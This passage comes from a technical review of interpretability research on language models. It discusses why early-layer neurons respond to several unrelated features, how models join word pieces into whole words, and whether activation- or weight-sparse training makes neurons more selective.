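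This neuron shows what gating allows, but it is in the last layer, and early neurons may behave differently. The tool's dataset covers every layer of OLMo-7B, so researchers could sort the responses of early neurons in the same way. If the tokens for each combination of signs form a coherent group, pooling the groups caused the apparent mixture. If the groups are still mixed, the mixture needs another explanation. Four kinds of response can hardly account for a neuron that fires on dozens of unrelated phrases, and signs can't explain the mixed neurons in OPT, GPT-2 or Pythia, which aren't gated.

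A neuron that responds with both signs can also be a small case of superposition, in which one feature makes it strongly positive and another makes it strongly negative, so the two features share one dimension. Shi and colleagues use a similar case to show how much recovering the features depends on the readout. As the features become rarer, a readout with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly, whereas any purely linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

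### Accidents of training

Features may share a neuron just because of the network's random initial weights. In *Incidental polysemanticity*, Lecomte and colleagues show this with a small network that has to reproduce $n$ features using $m$ hidden neurons, where $m$ is at least $n$. By chance, each feature starts with a slightly larger weight on one neuron than on any other, and training amplifies the difference.

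Each feature $i$ has a vector of weights $W_i$, one for each neuron. Ignoring constants, training increases a positive weight $w$ in this vector at the rate $(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2)\,w$, because larger weights reproduce the feature better. A penalty on the activations reduces every weight at the same constant rate $\lambda$. A weight therefore grows only if

$$w>\frac{\lambda}{1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2}$$

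This threshold rises as the length of $W_i$ approaches 1, eliminating more of the smaller weights until the feature has only one neuron left.

Two features start out with the same favourite neuron with a probability of $1/m$. If their weights on it have the same sign, each feature causes false alarms for the other, and at least one of them loses the neuron. If the signs are opposite, the ReLU at the network's output removes the false alarms, so nothing pushes the features apart. About half of the collisions are of this harmless kind, which gives roughly

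$$\frac{n^2}{4m}$$

mixed neurons. With 1,000 features and 4,000 neurons, there would be about 62, even though at least 3,000 neurons would have no feature at all. The experiments matched this trend. Mixed neurons become rare only when the number of neurons approaches the square of the number of features.

The mechanism doesn't transfer directly to early layers of language models. Developers rarely train these models with this penalty, and a ReLU or GELU neuron can't represent two features with strong activations of opposite sign. Lecomte and colleagues suggest that context could instead separate two features that never occur in the same kind of text.

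A commenter on the report objected that the network receives only one feature at a time, and predicted far fewer mixed neurons if features sometimes occurred together. The authors agreed this was worth testing, but replied that most unrelated features rarely coincide in practice. The objection is weaker for two-token phrases, which can't coincide at all.

Other toy models, including the network that Adler and colleagues trained, also show mixing without a shortage of neurons. In experiments by Jermyn and colleagues, the amount of mixing depended on the neurons' initial biases. When there were more neurons than features, networks that started with negative biases ended up with fewer mixed neurons and a lower loss than networks that started with biases around zero. The more mixed networks had therefore settled on a worse solution. When there were too few neurons, the more mixed networks did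 better, as expected under superposition.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* mentions that neurons could also become mixed by accident if random noise during training, such as dropout, which randomly switches off units, encourages networks to represent features redundantly. This seems less likely in the GPT-2 models that Gurnee and colleagues studied, because in those models dropout affects the MLP layer's output and not its individual neurons.

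Training the same model with wider layers could help show whether the mixing is accidental or caused by a shortage of neurons. If a shortage causes it, it should largely disappear once there are more neurons than useful features. In Lecomte and colleagues' network, where the mixing is accidental, doubling the number of neurons only halves the number of mixed ones. Testing this in a language model would be expensive, and nobody knows how many useful features there are.

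A test that needs less computation could adapt a remedy proposed by Lecomte and colleagues. They suggest copying a mixed neuron, halving the output weights of both copies, adding a little noise to the input weights and continuing training to see whether each copy takes over one feature. The extra neuron would also help if the layer had too few neurons for its features, so separating the features this way wouldn't show that the mixing was accidental. In OPT's early layers, however, researchers could replace a neuron that never fires with the copy, which would keep the number of neurons the same. If the features separated and the loss fell, the layer would already have had enough neurons to represent them separately.

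### Which explanations compete with a distributed code?

Rotated features are a distributed code because a combination of neurons carries each one, even though they involve no superposition. Compositions are also a distributed code if the items being represented are whole tokens rather than their separate properties.

A code is distributed only if it takes more than one neuron to identify a feature. A neuron that fires on British text, after commas or on words beginning with "s" can be understood without looking at the rest of the layer. So can a neuron for a union such as "baseball player". A gated neuron that uses its two signs for two features is a less obvious case. It may involve superposition, but the code isn't distributed, because the sign alone shows which feature is present.

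Accidents of training explain how mixing arises but not what form it takes. They produced a distributed code in Adler and colleagues' network, but in Lecomte and colleagues' network they left each feature with one neuron, which it sometimes shared. Both forms of mixing could also arise in a layer with too few neurons. *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, a later version of Lecomte and colleagues' work, presents accidental mixing as an addition to the usual explanation rather than a replacement for it.

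Several explanations can apply to the same neuron, as the baseball neuron's response to "External links" suggests. Finding a common theme in most of a neuron's responses doesn't rule out a shared code for the rest.

Gurnee and colleagues found three mixed neurons in Pythia 70M that together identify "social security". This case is the hardest to explain by assigning each neuron a single meaning. Position and the previous token can't produce the pattern, and a shared topic such as pensions would explain why the neurons fire on "social security" but not why they also fire on phrases as different as "prime factors". Rotated features or accidents of training could produce it, but the three neurons would still form a distributed code.

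## What do early layers do when they join word pieces?

Tokenizers often split a word into pieces that mean little by themselves. For example, Llama 2's tokenizer cuts "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern" (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024, *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*). Detokenization joins such pieces, or the words in a name or phrase, into a representation of the whole. If mixed neurons do this together, the model not only contains a shared code that a probe can read but also uses it.

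Suppose "poor" reaches the model as "po" and "or". The embedding of "or" is the same as when "error" is split into "err" and "or". The position of "po" receives no information from later tokens, so the model has to join the pieces at "or". Attention first has to bring information about "po" to that position. An MLP layer can then turn the combination into something close to what the model would have computed for the single token "poor".

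### Two halves of a word

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, tested this account on 8,933 English words that Llama 2 7B normally receives as single tokens. They split each word into pieces and measured the model's success at joining them by "canonicity", the cosine similarity at layer 30 of 32 between the residual stream at the last piece and the residual stream at the unsplit word's single token.

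When this similarity is higher, the model's top prediction for the next token more often matches its prediction after the whole word. The two matched 78% of the time for the most similar fifth of splits and 24% for the least similar fifth. The model handles "advanced" well when it is split into "ad" and "vanced", but after "advance" and "d" it predicts "raft" and "iet", as if "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet".

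Busigin and Pinter then built over 12,000 pairs in which one split succeeds, the other fails, and the two share a piece. They used activation patching, which copies one component's output from the successful run into the failed run and lets the failed run continue. They scored each patch by the share of the gap between the two runs that it closes. At 100%, the failed run would end up as close to the successful word's reference as the successful run does.

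| Shared piece | Successful split | Failed split | Gap closed by layer 1 attention | Gap closed by layer 1 MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | po + or (0.91) | err + or (0.48) | 53% | at most 28% |
| First | fo + lder (0.94) | fo + od (0.51) | 1% | 53% |

(The numbers after the examples are their similarities to the unsplit words. Layer 1 is the model's second layer.)

When the last piece is the same, the two runs can differ at that position only because of what attention brings from the first piece. When the first piece is the same, layer 1 attention writes nearly the same vector in both runs, so copying it changes almost nothing. Patches from unrelated words closed only 8% of the gap for attention and 12% for the MLP. The attention patch closed only 6% of the gap for ordinary word pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat", compared with 51% for split words on the same measure.

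Three attention heads together account for 39 of the 53 percentage points. The average cosine similarity between their outputs and the embedding of the whole word is only 0.053. Attention therefore seems to supply information about the first piece, and most of the joining seems to happen in later steps.

The 53% for the MLP is weaker evidence of joining than it looks, because "folder" and "food" differ in their last piece. The MLP's output may therefore carry information about "lder" alone as well as about "folder". For pairs with the same last piece, which avoid this problem, the MLP closes at most 28% of the gap. A useful control would be to copy the MLP output from "ho" and "lder". If that moved the failed run just as far towards "folder", the output would mainly carry information about the last piece.

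Setting the layer 1 MLP's output to zero at the last piece lowered the average similarity from 0.95 to 0.78. Removing the layer 0 MLP lowered it by a similar amount, while removing any single MLP after layer 3 left it above 0.93. Even without the layer 1 MLP, the successful splits had a higher average similarity than the worst fifth of all splits, which averaged 0.65. Other layers must therefore help join the pieces or compensate when the layer 1 MLP is removed.

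### Does a smooth response rule out a lookup?

In a lookup, one or a few neurons would recognise a particular combination of pieces and add a stored vector for the word. Busigin and Pinter tried to test for this by multiplying the layer 1 MLP's output by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 4. Similarity rose steadily from 0.78 at $\alpha=0$ to 0.95 at $\alpha=1$ and then declined. They found no threshold or step and concluded that the MLP does not retrieve words by discrete lookup.

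That conclusion doesn't follow, because the scaling happens after the neurons have fired. Multiplying the MLP's output by $\alpha$ changes its length but not which neurons contributed to it or in what proportions.

Suppose a single neuron recognises "po" followed by "or" and adds the vector (0, 1) to a stream of (1, 0). If the reference for "poor" points in the direction (1, 1), the similarity after scaling is

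$$\frac{1+\alpha}{\sqrt{2(1+\alpha^2)}}$$

This is 0.71 at $\alpha=0$, 0.95 at 0.5, 1 at 1, 0.95 at 2 and 0.86 at 4. A single all-or-nothing neuron therefore produces the same smooth rise and fall as the experiment. The result shows that later layers respond gradually to the strength of the MLP's output, but they could do this whether one neuron or many produced that output.

A better test would scale the part of the MLP's input that attention brings from "po" and record each neuron's activation at "or". A lookup neuron would stay nearly inactive until that signal passed a threshold. Researchers would have to examine each word separately, since averaging over words with different thresholds would smooth out the jumps in activation.

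On-off decisions and graded outputs can also coexist. In *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, Balogh (2026) treated neurons in GPT-2 Small as either "on" or "off" and could predict whether a token needed the MLP's nonlinear processing almost as well as with exact activations. The exact activations still helped to predict the size of the MLP's correction. This result comes mainly from the last layer, so it does not show that early layers work this way.

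### Longer words and other models

Words split into more pieces take more layers to join. Busigin and Pinter copied the whole residual stream at the last piece, one layer at a time, and looked for the first layer where the copy closed 80% of the gap. For words that differ in their first piece, Llama 2 7B reached 80% at layer 2 with two pieces and at layer 6 with six. The third piece added about three layers, and each further piece added less than one.

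The middle pieces pass information about the first piece to the last. When the researchers replaced the streams at all the middle positions with those from the failed run, the similarity at the last piece fell by up to 9% for three-piece words and 21% for five-piece words. The middle pieces were the same in both runs, so the drop must have come from information about the first piece that those positions had already picked up.

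They repeated the patching in twelve models:

| Model | Position encoding | Number of layers | Gap closed after layer 1 | First layer to close 80%: two / three / four pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | Rotary | 28 | 83% | 1 / 2 / 5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Rotary | 26 | 52% | 2 / 4 / 5 |
| Llama 2 7B | Rotary | 32 | 61% | 2 / 5 / 5 |
| Pythia 410M | Rotary | 24 | 74% | 3 / 5 / 6 |
| Pythia 1B | Rotary | 16 | 60% | 3 / 5 / 6 |
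| Pythia 6.9B | Rotary | 32 | 62% | 3 / 5 / 6 |
| BLOOM 7B1 | ALiBi | 30 | 51% | 5 / 10 / 17 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | Learned | 24 | 4% | 5 / 8 / 11 |
| GPT-2 Large | Learned | 36 | 2% | 7 / 13 / 15 |
| GPT-2 XL | Learned | 48 | 2% | 7 / 14 / 17 |
| OPT 1.3B | Learned | 24 | 26% | 7 / 10 / 11 |
| OPT 6.7B | Learned | 32 | 16% | 10 / 13 / 14 |

(The "gap closed" column is for two-piece words. ALiBi lowers attention scores in proportion to distance.)

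Models with rotary encoding join word pieces quickly, and models that learn a vector for each absolute position do so more slowly. GPT-J and GPT-Neo are a useful comparison because they share a tokenizer, training text and activation function. Busigin and Pinter suggest that relative encodings let a head pick out the previous token precisely in one step, while models with absolute positions first have to identify that token. They haven't tested this, and GPT-J and GPT-Neo differ in other ways. For example, GPT-J is over four times the size of GPT-Neo.

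Judging by its weights, GPT-2 Small's first layer has some of what it needs to join word pieces. In *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) split each first-layer attention score into terms for the tokens, their positions and combinations of the two. With "iens" as the current token, they scored all 50,257 tokens as possible earlier pieces. In head 7, the two highest-scoring tokens were "sap" and "Al", which complete "sapiens" and "Aliens". Averaged over current tokens, the head's scores separated frequent from infrequent pairs with an AUC of 0.88.

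The position terms favoured nearby tokens whatever the words were. This bias is less precise than attention to exactly the previous token, which may help explain why GPT-2 models spread the joining over many layers. Kamoda and colleagues analysed only attention, so their results don't show what the MLP neurons do with the pieces. The results also don't explain how the model avoids joining neighbouring tokens that are already complete words.

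### An inner lexicon

Artificial splits are unusual inputs. The tokenizer normally produces "poor" as one token, so the model has had little training on "po" followed by "or" as a spelling of it. Busigin and Pinter's method also can't cover rare words and names that the tokenizer always splits, because they have no single-token version to use as a reference.

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) took the stream's vector at the last piece of such a word and inserted it into a new prompt that asked Llama 2 7B to repeat the word. Vectors from the best layers, around layers 5 to 7, made the model produce the complete word 64% of the time. For 77% of words, a vector from at least one layer worked. They conclude that the model has an "inner lexicon" of words beyond the tokenizer's vocabulary.

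They also made nonwords by reshuffling the pieces of real words. A simple classifier could barely distinguish words from nonwords in the first few layers, but its accuracy rose sharply between layers 2 and 6 and peaked at 89% in layer 13. Using the second-to-last piece instead of the last gave only 61%, so the model seems to register that a word is complete, not just that its pieces often occur together.

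To test the role of the MLPs, Kaplan and colleagues artificially split words, such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing", and identified the MLP outputs that pointed most closely to the whole word's embedding. Removing these outputs, from about 5% of layers, cut recovery of the word from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number of outputs at random had little effect. The test is partly circular, since it removes vectors that point to the word and then checks whether the residual stream still points to it.

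A second test avoids this problem by measuring the model's answers. When country names were split in two, the model named the correct capital 88% of the time. Removing outputs at random lowered this to 74%, and removing the outputs that pointed to the country's name lowered it to 41%.

Kaplan and colleagues could usually match an artificially split word to its embedding only from layer 8 on, with a peak around layer 15, whereas Busigin and Pinter closed most of the gap by layer 2. The results are compatible because the methods measure different things. Patching layer 2 shows that the stream contains enough information for later layers to finish joining the word's pieces. Matching the stream to an embedding requires the word to be the clearest thing in the stream and to have the same format as the embedding table.

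Early layers build some words in stages. In *Defragmenting Language Models*, Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026) decoded intermediate pieces from Qwen3-30B-A3B in several languages. The tokenizer splits the name "Layla" into "L", "ay" and "la". "Lay" became readable at "ay" in the first layer, and "Layla" became readable at "la" in the fifth.

Models can recover words from single letters. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) fed questions to three models one character at a time. On an easy science test, 97% of the original tokens became readable in Gemma 2 9B's best layer, 70% in Llama 3.2 3B's and 54% in Qwen2.5 7B's. Accuracy fell by 4 points in Gemma, 36 in Llama and 2 in Qwen, so the share of readable tokens doesn't predict how much accuracy different models lose.

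Yang and colleagues blocked attention between characters of the same word in the first five layers, and fewer words were readable as a result. They also removed each word's direction from the residual stream, starting at different layers, and accuracy fell most when they started early. This supports a role for early recovery, but starting early also means removing the direction in more layers, which could explain the larger drop.

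### When the pieces disappear

As a representation of the whole word forms in the residual stream, the word's pieces become harder to recover. Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on Llama 2 7B's residual stream to recover the current token and its neighbours. By around layer 10, the current and previous tokens had become much harder to recover at the last token of a name or multi-piece word, but not at other tokens.

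They turned the pattern into a score for any sequence of tokens. The score adds up how much the probes' probability for each correct token in the sequence falls between layers 1 and 9, then subtracts similar falls for tokens outside it. In 500 Wikipedia articles, the score picked out about 1,800 sequences for Llama 2, and 45% of them were multi-piece words or names. But it found under 2% of the multi-piece words in the text, and for Llama 3 8B only 5% of the sequences it picked out were words or names.

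Erasure therefore suggests that joining may have happened, but it isn't a reliable test. A linear probe can also fail to recover a token because the model has re-encoded it in another form. OPT has token detectors that suppress their own tokens, which suggests one way neurons could remove the pieces, but Feucht and colleagues didn't look at neurons.

### How local is early processing?

If early layers specialise in joining pieces, they should depend mainly on the last few tokens. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested this by cutting long passages down to their final tokens and checking how much the residual stream at the last token changed. They first subtracted the average stream, because a component shared by all tokens would make any two streams look similar.

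With five tokens of context, the streams were most alike in the early layers and gradually diverged up to about layer 10. Similarity was much lower with only the current token, even after layer 0, so the early layers were using nearby tokens and not just preserving the embedding. Similarity was still below 1 with ten tokens of context, and the team calls this a "soft specialisation". The first-layer neurons in GPT-2 Small that respond to British or American text are an example of early layers using wider context.

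The amount of context needed also depended on the type of token. After layer 0, ten tokens of context were almost enough to reproduce the stream for word pieces and less common words. They were less adequate for common words such as "and", and least adequate for punctuation. This may be because the model has to assemble a word from its pieces before gathering wider context there, whereas at a comma it can start gathering information about the whole clause immediately.

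Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) found in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* that early attention heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models also attend more to the previous five tokens than later heads do. They propose detokenization as the first of four stages of processing, partly because deleting the first layer ruins a model's predictions while deleting a middle layer does little damage. The deletion result is weak evidence for detokenization in particular, because Pythia's first MLP layer can't join tokens, yet deleting it would still remove an input that later layers rely on for every token.

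### How many neurons do the joining?

Nobody has counted the neurons that join word pieces into a word. Busigin and Pinter patched the output of the whole MLP layer, which has about 11,000 neurons in Llama 2 7B. Kaplan and colleagues also removed whole MLP outputs. They call the lexicon "soft", meaning that several vectors combine to form a word and that more than one layer may store it, but this doesn't establish how many neurons write each vector.

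The model is unlikely to have a separate neuron for each possible split, because there are so many. The 8,933 words in Busigin and Pinter's pool can often be split in more than one place, and a separate neuron for each unusual split would have helped little in training. The model could instead reuse neurons that respond to parts of words, or to many unrelated combinations.

The best evidence suggests that many neurons in several layers join the parts of people's names. When Google DeepMind's team blocked the connections between MLP layers 2 to 6 in Pythia 2.8B, the model became clearly worse at recalling athletes' sports. Later layers therefore appear to build on the results of earlier ones. This counts against a simpler scheme the team considered, in which each neuron combines a first name with a surname and directly adds everything the model knows about that person. The team also removed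 neurons one at a time and measured the effect on nine facts about Michael Jordan. Mostly different neurons mattered for each fact, but this may reflect how the model recalls facts as much as how it joins the name.

Researchers can isolate a small set of neurons for a grammatical task. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) studied how Pythia 1B chooses "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". They ranked neurons at the subject with the same gradient-based method as *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, then tested the top-ranked ones. Replacing these neurons' activations with averages should remove the preference for the correct verb, and replacing them with activations from "The key" should shift the preference to "is". A set of 18 neurons captured most of the effect. However, this task only requires the model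 to distinguish singular from plural, while joining word pieces requires it to tell thousands of words apart.

The same approach could show whether mixed neurons join word pieces. Pythia 1B would be a good choice because the phrase probes, the split-word patching and the grammar experiment all used it. Researchers would take a successful and a failed split and rank the 24,576 neurons in layers 1 to 3 at the last piece. They would then copy only the top $k$ activations from the successful run into the failed one and calculate

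$$\frac{S_k-S_{\text{fail}}}{S_{\text{success}}-S_{\text{fail}}}$$

where $S$ is the similarity to the successful word's reference. If the two runs start at 0.95 and 0.43, a set of neurons that raises the failed run to 0.69 closes half of the gap. The researchers would compare this with copying all the neurons in those layers, and with copying equally active neurons chosen at random. Replacing the same neurons with their averages in the successful run would show whether the model needs them.

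Researchers would also have to record each important neuron's activity on a wide range of text to see what else it responds to. With dedicated neurons, removing a word's set would damage that word and its close relatives, and the neurons would rarely fire on anything else. With a sparse shared code, each neuron would fire for many unrelated words. Removing one neuron would slightly damage all of those words, while removing a word's whole set would seriously damage only that word. If the effect grew slowly with $k$ and no small set stood out, the joining would depend on a dense code.

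The size of the set alone wouldn't answer the question. *Computation in Superposition: Two Handcrafted Models* describes a hand-built network that memorises any number of name pairs with two neurons and no superposition. Researchers would therefore need to compare the sets for many words. They would also need to repeat the test on phrases such as "social security", using the model's next-token predictions because a phrase has no single token to serve as a reference.

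## Can training make early neurons more selective?

Early neurons may respond to several unrelated features because sharing neurons this way helps a model predict text. If so, training the model to share less should make its neurons more selective but its predictions worse. Predictions should suffer little if the sharing is only an accident of training. Studies of other networks have produced conflicting results. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of interpretability research, reports that one group found that models perform better when their neurons are less monosemantic (less dedicated to a single feature), while another found that monosemanticity rises with a model's capacity. Several teams have since trained language models specifically to have more selective neurons.

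### An activation function that favours concentrated activity

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual GELU with a function they call SoLU:

$$\text{SoLU}(x)_i=x_i\cdot\frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

The softmax function sets the fraction. It divides a total of 1 among the layer's neurons and gives most of it to the neurons with the largest inputs. In a layer of four neurons, the inputs (4, 0, 0, 0) become about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), so a feature with its own neuron passes almost unchanged. The inputs (1, 1, 1, 1) become (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), so a feature spread over all four loses three quarters of its strength.

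With SoLU alone, the models performed about as well as ordinary models 30–50% smaller, and the drop in performance was greater for larger models. The team then added a LayerNorm after SoLU, which shifts and rescales the layer's activations to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This almost completely eliminated the drop. At every size up to 50 billion parameters, the new models performed like ordinary models 0.95 to 1.05 times their size.

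### Rating 660 neurons

To find out whether the neurons had become easier to interpret, three of the researchers rated 660 of them without knowing which model each came from. They took 60 neurons from each of ten models, a SoLU model and an ordinary one at each of five sizes (1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers). Another 60 came from a 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but no SoLU. Raters spent one or two minutes per neuron looking at the text that activated it most strongly, and marked the neuron interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations.

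In the models with up to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to about 60%. With 64 layers, the share rose only from 33% to 42%, a difference of five neurons between two samples of 60, which could easily be chance. The model with only the extra LayerNorm fell about halfway between the ordinary and SoLU versions, so the activation function may not account for the whole increase.

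SoLU seemed to help most in the early layers, where the team had made almost no progress with ordinary models. Many early neurons responded to words or phrases made of several tokens. One, for example, fired on the "ing" that completes "Trending". Three neurons responded to "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans respectively, and none fired on the English word. Others distinguished "<" in Python from the same character in chat logs or in HTML. Neurons in the middle layers responded to more abstract features, and one fired on numbers only when they were counts of people.

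These early neurons mostly detect a token in a particular context. That fits Foote and colleagues' finding that, in a six-layer SoLU model, the current token alone poorly predicted whether a first-layer neuron would fire. It also fits the later suggestion from the work on toy models that ordinary early neurons are mixed because each combination of token and language is rare.

### How a shared code can survive

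The LayerNorm that restored performance may also have made it practical again for the model to spread a feature across several neurons. Suppose a layer has eight neurons. A feature that gives one neuron an input of 4 produces a SoLU activation of about 3.5, while a feature that gives four neurons an input of 1 produces only about 0.18 on each. After LayerNorm rescales both patterns to the same overall length, the single neuron is 3.0 above the silent neurons and the four neurons are each 2.0 above them, so later layers can read both features easily.

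If the two features occur together on different neurons, the four shared neurons end up only 0.04 above the inactive ones. A spread-out code therefore works as long as no neuron fires strongly at the same time. Such a code is also easy to miss, because Elhage and colleagues interpreted the activations before the LayerNorm, where 0.18 looks negligible beside 3.5.

One neuron showed signs of this. It seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially as descriptions of body parts. One of the researchers sorted about a thousand examples from before and after the LayerNorm. Among weak activations, unrelated text was much more common after the LayerNorm than before it. The test was informal, and he knew which group each example came from, but the team thought the difference was too striking to be due to bias.

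The team later became more pessimistic about the ratings for a related reason. They had hoped that a neuron with one meaning at high activations would usually have one meaning at low activations too. SoLU weakens that connection because it encourages strong activations to have one meaning while letting other features use the weak ones. The rise from 35% to 60% therefore shows that more neurons have a clear main feature, but not that more neurons respond to only one feature.

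Elhage and colleagues treat the recovery in performance as circumstantial evidence for superposition, because the model improved once features could share neurons again. But they originally added the LayerNorm to fix the scale of the activations and make training easier, and it may have helped for that reason. Softmax divides its total among thousands of neurons in a real layer, so most outputs are tiny. A useful control would be to multiply SoLU's output by a fixed number instead, which would correct the average scale without specifically boosting spread-out patterns. If performance stayed low, the case for superposition would be stronger.

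### Setting weak activations to zero

A stricter constraint removes weak activations altogether. In the TopK models that Takahashi and colleagues trained, all but the last two layers keep only the 64 largest coordinates of the hidden state and set the rest to zero. The paper calls these coordinates neurons, though they aren't MLP neurons.

The results for their 24-layer models show a considerable cost. (Lower perplexity is better, and LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage.)

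| Model | Coordinates | Perplexity | ARC-Easy science questions | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,024 | 11.76 | 56.3% | 31.6% |
| TopK | 1,024 | 14.96 | 30.5% | 33.3% |
| Ordinary | 2,048 | 9.33 | 64.1% | 38.8% |
| TopK | 2,048 | 11.63 | 32.6% | 35.1% |

On ARC-Easy, the TopK models score not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, although Takahashi and colleagues describe accuracy as largely on par with that of ordinary models. Doubling the number of coordinates makes up for the worse perplexity but not for the lower accuracy on these questions.

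Most of the increase in perplexity seems to come from constraining the last layers. In an eight-layer model, perplexity was 14.67 without the constraint, 16.13 with the first six layers constrained, 17.06 with seven and 19.40 with all eight. The first six layers added 1.46, and the last two added 3.27. This is surprising if sharing matters most in early layers. However, the final layers have to score 32,000 possible next tokens directly, which may be especially hard with only 64 active coordinates. The result also may not carry over to MLP neurons.

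Token entropy measures how widely a unit's activity spreads over the vocabulary. It was between 6 and 7 in all the constrained layers, compared with about 9.4 in the first six layers of an ordinary model. If these are natural logarithms, the values are equivalent to activity spread evenly over 400 to 1,100 tokens in the constrained layers and about 12,000 in the ordinary model, so the constrained units were still far from responding to a single word.

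Forcing most coordinates to be inactive could explain most of this drop in entropy. With 64 of 1,024 coordinates active, the average coordinate is active at one position in 16. If it responded to a random sixteenth of the vocabulary, its entropy would drop by about ln 16, or 2.8, which is close to the drop that Takahashi and colleagues measured. The lower entropy shows that the token strongly affects which coordinates are active, but the tokens that activate a given coordinate could still be unrelated.

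Some coordinates have a clear meaning. Coordinate 894 responds to "work", and increasing it in layer 22 made the model write about engines and power plants. For roughly the first thousand training steps, it was selective for "work" only in the lower layers, but later it was selective in nearly all layers. Layers share the same coordinates, so a selective response in a late layer may have originated in an early one.

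### Fewer connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) limited the connections between units as well as the units' activity. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. About one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in their sparsest models, and up to a quarter of the activations at each point in the network could be nonzero. A neuron with so few connections can't easily combine dozens of unrelated phrases.

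The models learned to predict Python code. Their circuits for 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same overall loss. But a weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of similar ability. Much of this is due to hardware and training methods that suit dense matrices, so the figure is a poor estimate of how much sharing neurons helps a model.

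The circuit for quotation marks begins in the first MLP layer. One signal is positive for single and double opening quotes, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single quotes. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening quote and the second to copy its type. Gao and colleagues call the two signals neurons, but their diagram shows them as channels of the residual stream, and a GELU neuron's own output can't go far below zero.

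Even this clean circuit doesn't have one unit per token. Both signals respond to both quotes, and the sum and difference of the signals distinguish one quote from the other. This is a distributed code without superposition, like the earlier example of French text and computer code. Someone who expected each unit to detect one token would call both signals mixed, although each represents a useful property.

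Signals further along the circuits depend on more context. One channel in the same circuit is positive throughout a double-quoted string, negative throughout a single-quoted one and close to zero elsewhere. In another circuit, a channel measures how deeply a list is nested. Gao and colleagues chose the first example for its clarity and found that other units, especially in circuits for harder tasks, still had several functions. They suggest that a little superposition within small groups of units might be useful even under this constraint.

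Detecting single tokens was also unusually easy here. The tokenizer has only 2,048 tokens, and most of the models have 2,048 residual channels, so each token could have its own channel. The models also have a separate table that predicts the next token from the current one, so the MLP layers don't need to memorise common pairs. GPT-2 Medium, by contrast, has far more tokens than residual channels and no such table.

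### Keywords and constructs

In *CSP-Atlas*, Wilam (2026) compared the layers of one of these models more systematically. Wilam recorded which units were active on code containing a construct such as `break`, then removed those that were also active when the word appeared only in a comment, a string or a name. The share that remained should reflect the construct and not just the word. The "neurons" here are the 2,048 coordinates of an MLP layer's output, so they aren't the layer's hidden neurons either.

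| Layer | One-line statements, such as `break` | Other keyword constructs, such as `for` | Built-in names, such as `print` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.1% | 4.7% | 0.9% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 3.2% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 23.1% | 6.3% | 1.8% |
| 4 | 26.9% | 8.4% | 4.9% |
| 5 | 30.4% | 9.0% | 3.0% |
| 6 | 23.4% | 9.7% | 4.4% |
| 7 | 17.6% | 6.1% | 2.6% |

Wilam concludes that layer 1 responds almost purely to tokens and that the response to constructs peaks around layer 5. The second claim is better supported. Wilam measured only the last position of each prompt, and the keyword often came earlier. A unit active on nearly all code would appear in both sets of prompts and be counted as responding to the token, even if its activity had nothing to do with that token. The near-zero figures for layer 1 could therefore mean that neither the word nor the construct had much effect on the last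 position by that layer.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set one MLP weight at a time to zero and found where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule describing those places, and they tested the rule on new text. The rules held up reliably for 15% of the nonzero weights in a model from Gao and colleagues and for 9.6% in a weight-sparse model of children's stories. The share was 1.5% for a dense version of the story model and 0.4% for Pythia 70M.

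Most of the rules checked for a particular token or a small set of tokens. This may be partly because the method allowed only rules about nearby tokens. In one neuron that fired mainly on numbers, different input weights mattered for numbers with one, two and three digits. The neuron has one clear meaning, but it combines several narrower detectors, as a neuron that responds to a union of several sets of tokens would.

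We can infer little about the neurons in dense models from these models' low figures. A dedicated "weather" neuron in a dense model could have a thousand input weights that each contribute slightly to the match. The neuron would have a clear purpose even though no single weight would.

The circuits also need checking against the full model. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduced the smaller circuits on two of three language tasks, with a weaker result on the third. But some units changed meaning when Drori removed the rest of the network. One in layer 0 responded positively to male names in the full model and negatively to female names in the reduced one. The same procedure could also find a circuit of about 30 units for a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. Drori blames the method of extracting circuits,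 not sparse training. A description of an early unit should therefore come from its activity in the full model.

### Eight neurons at a time

The more recent *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) applies the constraint directly to the MLP neurons of a five-layer model trained on short children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 ReLU neurons, and only the eight most active keep their values on any token. No LayerNorm directly follows this step to amplify weak activity.

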